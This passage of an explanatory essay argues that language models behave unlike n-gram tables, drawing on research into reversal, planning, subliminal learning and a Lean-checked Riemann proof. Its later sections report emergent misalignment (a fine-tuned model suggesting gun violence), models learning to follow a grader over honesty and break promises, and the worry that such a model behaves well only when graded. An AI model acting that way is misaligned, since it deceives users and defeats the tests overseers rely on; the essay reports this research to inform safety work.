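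An n-gram table has the same limitation, because the sentence about Hawthorne adds to the counts for what follows "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is" but not for what follows "Uriah Hawthorne is".

Next-token training has a similar effect on a network. In the simplest transformer, with no blocks, the score for B after A comes from the embedding of A and the output numbers for B, while the score for A after B comes from the embedding of B and the output numbers for A. These are different parameters, so learning one direction need not change the other. A larger network has more ways to connect the two directions, but next-token training does little to create that connection for a fact that always appears in the same order.

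The direction of training therefore seems to matter more than whether the model is a neural network. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a network that learns to fill in blanks, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also greatly improved results by training models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping the words of each name in order. They point out that most facts are rare, so many may appear in only one order even across the whole internet.

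Training a network to answer reversed questions may only add a second entry to the table. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) trained networks to fill in hidden words on either side of a fact. One type of network then answered between 60% and 100% of reversed questions correctly on three sets of facts, but accuracy fell to zero if the first name in each fact was never hidden during training. The networks' representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. The researchers found no consistent linear step from one to the other, though they did not look for more complex ones. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that networks store certain facts and their reverses as separate entries.

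Networks do much better when the fact is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) put all the facts about the invented celebrities in Gemini 1.5 Flash's prompt, and the model nearly always chose the right name for each description. After ordinary training on the same facts, it was almost always wrong, worse than guessing, because it tended to choose names that had followed a description in training.

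Counting cannot explain why models answer reversed questions correctly when the facts are in the prompt. A bigram table built from the prompt would record what follows a name, but to answer a reversed question, the network has to find the description and then retrieve the name before it. A basic induction head has the same problem.

Lampinen and colleagues also found that a model could sometimes reverse facts after ordinary training when the facts were part of a larger body of knowledge. A model that learns "birds include eagles" may also learn that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to connect eagles with birds. The model's accuracy on reversed facts was above chance but well below its accuracy when the facts were in the prompt.

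The problem persists in more recent models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The models generally did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones. But they did no worse on reversed questions when they could choose from several answers, so they had stored some connection that they could recognise but not always recall.

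Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts the models had stored but could not recall directly, and helped especially with reversed questions. A model can suggest several possible children for Mary Lee Pfeiffer, recall each one's mother, and keep the one whose mother is Pfeiffer. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) trained a model to propose and check candidates in this way. The model did better than it did without reasoning, but still had difficulty reversing isolated facts from memory. People have a milder version of the problem, for example when they try to recite the alphabet backwards.

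### Stacking blocks under other names

Kambhampati tested whether GPT-4 plans or retrieves by altering planning problems. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the solver gets a starting arrangement of blocks, a list of allowed moves and a goal, such as having block A on block B. Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with different words, such as "attack" for "pick up". Ordinary planning programs do equally well on both because they don't use the meanings of the words.

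*PlanBench* (2022) reports that GPT-4 solved about 34% of ordinary planning problems, but only 4.3% when the problems were renamed with misleading words and 2% when they were renamed with random strings. Later models without special training in reasoning also did badly on the renamed problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3.1 405B solved up to 62.6% of the ordinary problems but at most 3.5% of the renamed ones. They concluded that approximate retrieval is not enough for general planning.

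The preview version of o1 solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. These problems had three to five blocks. It solved just 23.6% of ordinary problems with six to twenty blocks.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, including some with hundreds of blocks. The researchers generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, then replaced every name with a random string. A separate program checked each plan.

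| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a planning program) | 234 | 234 |

With random names, DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure, and it may have seen similar problems in training, which could explain its smaller drop. But on the four kinds it never identified, the number it solved also fell only slightly, from 141 to 134.

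Some language models still depend on the names used in a problem. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced the terms in Blocksworld, a planning problem, a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no replacements to 40% when every term was new, although the shortest solutions stayed the same. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its moves were illegal or badly formed.

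Models may have more trouble reading the problem than planning. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) found that badly chosen names still made several reasoning models perform worse. In one test, however, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 60% to 98% when it first translated the names back into ordinary ones. A system that could only match word sequences would have little to base that translation on, because the only clues are in how the moves work.

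A count-based model would fail with both the new names and the ordinary ones, since it cannot keep track of where the blocks are. People also often find a puzzle harder when its terms are unfamiliar. GPT-4's collapse was good evidence that it relied on familiar wording, but language models in general are no longer limited in this way.

### Easy questions, asked again

Even models that solve hard planning problems sometimes get simple questions wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

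The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when a question counted as correct only if they answered it and its close variants correctly on every try. A defender of the n-gram comparison could argue that a system with a general rule should not fail when the wording changes slightly.

But small, random errors would also lower the score. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61%. So the lower score doesn't show that the models depend on exact wording. Kelly and colleagues also built each group from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so difficult cases are more common in the test than in everyday use.

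The kind of mistake matters more for the comparison with n-gram models. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and errors such as miscounting mugs have no obvious connection with how often one word follows another. A count-based model of text could not take the visual part of the test. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols. The gap between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least reliable.

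## What does the comparison get wrong about how models behave?

People who think of a language model as an n-gram model will expect, for example, that new training text changes its answers only to prompts resembling that text, and that it cannot supply a fact that no document states. A count-based model with backoff would behave this way. Developers who expect the same of a neural language model may remove too little from its training data or test it too narrowly. Most of the evidence below does not count against a looser comparison, which lets the model generalise freely between contexts, but that comparison predicts very little.

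### Flawed code and hostile answers

If a developer adds several thousand programs with security flaws to the training text of a count-based model, the counts after strings of code change, but the counts after "My friend betrayed me, so I will" do not. The model's ordinary conversation changes only through backoff, because words that are common in code become slightly more probable everywhere.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialised set of examples) using flawed programs of this kind. The requests in the examples never asked for flaws, but the answers contained them. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the fine-tuned model then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that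 the examples presented as teaching material. The teaching examples also contained insecure code, so they would have changed a table of code sequences in much the same way. They differed mainly in the apparent reason for writing the code.

Most of the model's answers remained harmless. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports original misalignment rates of 20% on a few selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. It also compares models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, because any narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave somewhat worse. This training used only 5,400 examples and 43 steps. In one test, the DeepSeek-V3.1 model trained on secure code completed a sentence with "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code wrote "track them down and confront them with a gun".

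Code is not essential. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in several fields, including car maintenance, and after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. Good advice did not cause it. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice that produced it in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. One very small change to a network, a rank-1 adapter, was enough. Such an adapter changes the output of one matrix W using two learned lists of numbers, a and b:

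new output = Wx + (a · x) b

The adapter can only move the output along the line given by b, and the input x determines how far and in which of the two directions. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter has 8,192 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in the matrix. It can't make a separate change for each topic, so a change that makes medical advice worse can easily affect answers about friendship too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports that fine-tuning shifted a network's activations in overlapping directions for training prompts and unrelated test prompts.

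A plausible explanation is that pretraining text comes from many kinds of writers, and those who give harmful advice on one subject tend to be hostile on others. Researchers have found features for a "misaligned persona" inside these models, and could control the effect by changing those features. This would still be a statistical pattern in the training text, but one involving characters and motives, which a table of five-word sequences doesn't record.

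The effect also varies more than its name suggests. Zhang and colleagues found large differences between questions, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models can misbehave at the same overall rate but in different ways.

### A city known only by its distances

If "City 50337" and "Paris" never occur together in the training text, a count-based model has no count linking them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could connect such names to the real cities. They gave Paris, Tokyo, Lagos, New York and São Paulo random names like "City 50337" and fine-tuned the model to predict their distances and compass directions from known cities at least 2,000 km away. One example gave the distance between City 50337 and Sydney as 16,900 km. They added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match any the model had memorised.

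One distance places the unknown city on a circle around Sydney. A second usually leaves two possible locations, and a third rules out one of them. No single training example contains the answer. Yet when the researchers asked what city the name stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It also assigned a 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

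GPT-3.5 had probably read many real distances from Paris. It may therefore have learned a representation of "City 50337" like that of "Paris" because similar numbers followed both, much as the representation of "dog" comes to resemble that of "cat". That would be a statistical way of reaching the answer, but backoff does not work that way.

This explanation fits the other tasks less well. In one of them, the model was trained on inputs and outputs of simple functions with meaningless names, such as "rkadzu". It could then write many of the functions in Python, including some with unusual constants, such as x + 883. It could also work out the input from the output, although the training examples always went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't appear because the model could already invert simple functions.

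In another task, models were fine-tuned on the results of individual coin flips. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. When asked about the coin's bias, 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models gave the correct value a higher probability than the other value. A count table would also contain the frequency of heads, but it could not use that frequency to answer a question about the coin.

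GPT-3.5 did worse when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. They had not tried to find the best prompts, but the result suggests that the model combined the evidence during training rather than recalling examples when asked. The ability was unreliable, especially with complicated functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the researchers thought that models in 2024 were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because that would take much more complex inference.

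### A preference in a list of numbers

The distances were at least evidence about Paris. A list such as "845, 778, 982" tells a human reader nothing about cats, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that such lists can pass a liking for cats from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give a model the instruction "You love cats." This model is the teacher.
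2. They ask the teacher for lists of numbers and filter out anything that refers to cats.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. The student never receives the instruction.
4. They ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

When a student model is trained on number sequences from a teacher model prompted to prefer cats, the student often names cats more than it did before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes the answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model. A count-based student would learn which numbers the teacher produces most often, but nothing about animals.

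The experiment generally works only if teacher and student start from the same weights. To see why, suppose the instruction adds the vector (0.5, 0) to the teacher's activations, which raises each token's score by the dot product of this vector and the token's weights. Suppose also that these weights happen to be (1, 1) for the number 482 and (2, 0) for "cat". The teacher's score for 482 then rises by 0.5 and its score for "cat" by 1, so 482 appears in the lists more often than the student predicts.

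During fine-tuning, gradient descent gives the student its own vector, which grows in the direction (1, 1) until the score for 482 has also risen by 0.5. The vector is then (0.25, 0.25), which raises the student's score for "cat" by 0.5, half as much as in the teacher. If the student instead comes from a different model, whose weights are (1, 1) for 482 but (1, −1) for "cat", fine-tuning on the same lists produces the same vector but doesn't change the score for "cat".

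The numbers therefore carry the preference only for a network that happens to link 482 and "cat" in the same way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a similar explanation for this condition, and notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. Part of the signal may be in how often each number appears. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), small Pythia models passed on a preference for dogs more successfully later in pretraining, when the teacher's choice of first number had also become more predictable. Even if counts of the numbers contained the whole signal, you couldn't tell from them that it concerned dogs.

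Researchers still disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only small adapters. Other researchers also found the effect only with these adapters, but think LoRA is only part of the explanation. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), one group has passed traits between models of different designs using ordinary language instead of numbers, so identical starting weights may not be necessary for every kind of text. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up related preferences as well as the teacher's own.

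### From likely words to rewarded ones

In pretraining, a model gets the lowest loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. If 90% of the answers to some question on the web are wrong, the best prediction of that text is a wrong answer 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes the target. The model writes several answers, a grader scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Many versions also penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. Perfect training would then give:

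P(answer) ∝ P_before(answer) × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with β = 0.25. The right answer's weight is 0.1 × e⁴, or about 5.5, and the wrong one's is 0.9, so the model now answers correctly 86% of the time. The old frequencies still matter as a starting point, but they matter less as the penalty weakens or the reward grows.

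The grader may not reward exactly what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models come to follow the grader when the two conflict. They took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise.

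| Snapshot | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both snapshots learned from the same kinds of document, so the documents alone can't explain why the gap grew from 16 points to 78. The researchers also made sure the documents described only what each side preferred, not how AI models behave, so the snapshots had no examples of AI behaviour to copy. On 14 coding tests, the late snapshots were also more likely to follow the grader's style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead contrasted the preferences of users and company leaders, behaviour changed comparatively little over the training run.

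Training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points. These results concern coding tasks, and the o3 snapshots are not the model OpenAI released. But the results do show that the same text can affect a model very differently depending on what earlier training rewarded, a difference that counts of the text would not predict.

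### A proof that nobody had written

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) announced the news under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, then had to explain to many readers that he was being ironic.

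The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Five days later, Anthropic staff posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checks that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

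Claude could not have copied the proof, because no earlier one existed. It could still have recombined known steps, as every mathematician does. But joining sequences that often occur together would not be enough. If each of the 76,000 lines in the shorter version had an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 10^−33.

Checking makes long proofs much more feasible, because a program can reject a wrong line and try again. But Lean tests only whether a step is valid, not whether it helps complete the proof. If a proof needs ten good choices in a row, with 1,000 valid options each time, there are 10^30 possible sequences. If the model can narrow each choice to three options, that leaves 59,049. The checker can't narrow the options, so the model or a person has to.

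Alpöge did some of the work on the proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an account in which he had found a way to combine two ideas in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation for the real problem. Claude then did most of the work, including making a surprising choice about how long a chain of constructions to use. The main steps took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) argues that current AI could not have done this without an exceptional mathematician. That may be right for this proof, but new results don't always need so much guidance. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that OpenAI released hundreds of results in October, most of them from a single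 prompt.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching far more moves than a person can. He used a program to sort the steps of five proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Zador is not a mathematician, and the program sorted the steps by file names and the names of results, but wide search is still a plausible part of Claude's approach. The model would be searching through mathematical ideas, guided by what it had learned about which ones might work together, and an n-gram model's word counts can't provide that guidance.

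Writing a known proof in Lean is a different achievement from finding a new proof. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had done the former for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in 1995.

### Filters, tests and failed attempts

Developers might try to keep a model from learning something dangerous by deleting every passage that states it. This works well against copying, and it probably removes many obscure facts that a model could learn only from a few passages. But a model may infer a deleted fact from the remaining passages, as GPT-3.5 did with Paris. Word filters also miss a preference hidden in lists of numbers. Developers who train one model on another's output therefore need to know what the output contains, how the model that produced it behaves, and whether the two models started from the same weights.

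Reading the training data is also a poor way to predict behaviour. A model trained on flawed programs can threaten violence, even though the programs contain no threats. Testing the finished model is better, but a narrow set of tests can miss misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions after training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. But it still often gave misaligned answers to two of the eight when the prompt began with an instruction resembling those in the insecure-code training.

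A reward-seeking model could also pass safety tests because it expects a grader to reward good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model might act differently when no grader is present. To check for this, researchers have to change what the model has learned about the grader, or test it where nothing suggests that anyone is grading.

Failures are easy to misread too. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a lower bound in a related problem from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quoted Anthropic as not expecting the same techniques to lead to a proof. Three months later, a different argument proved the hypothesis. The August attempt tested one model in one set-up, so it did not show what a model could do with new ideas, more time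 and an expert's help. GPT-4's trouble with renamed planning puzzles was also a poor guide to how later models would perform. For a safety decision, a failed test is useful evidence only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed.

It would be just as wrong to conclude that these models understand things as people do. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that the ability behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A model that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. A small shift in a network's activations can produce emergent misalignment, so it doesn't require malice. Subliminal learning is unlike counting words, but it is also unlike human learning, since no person would come to love cats by reading lists of numbers.
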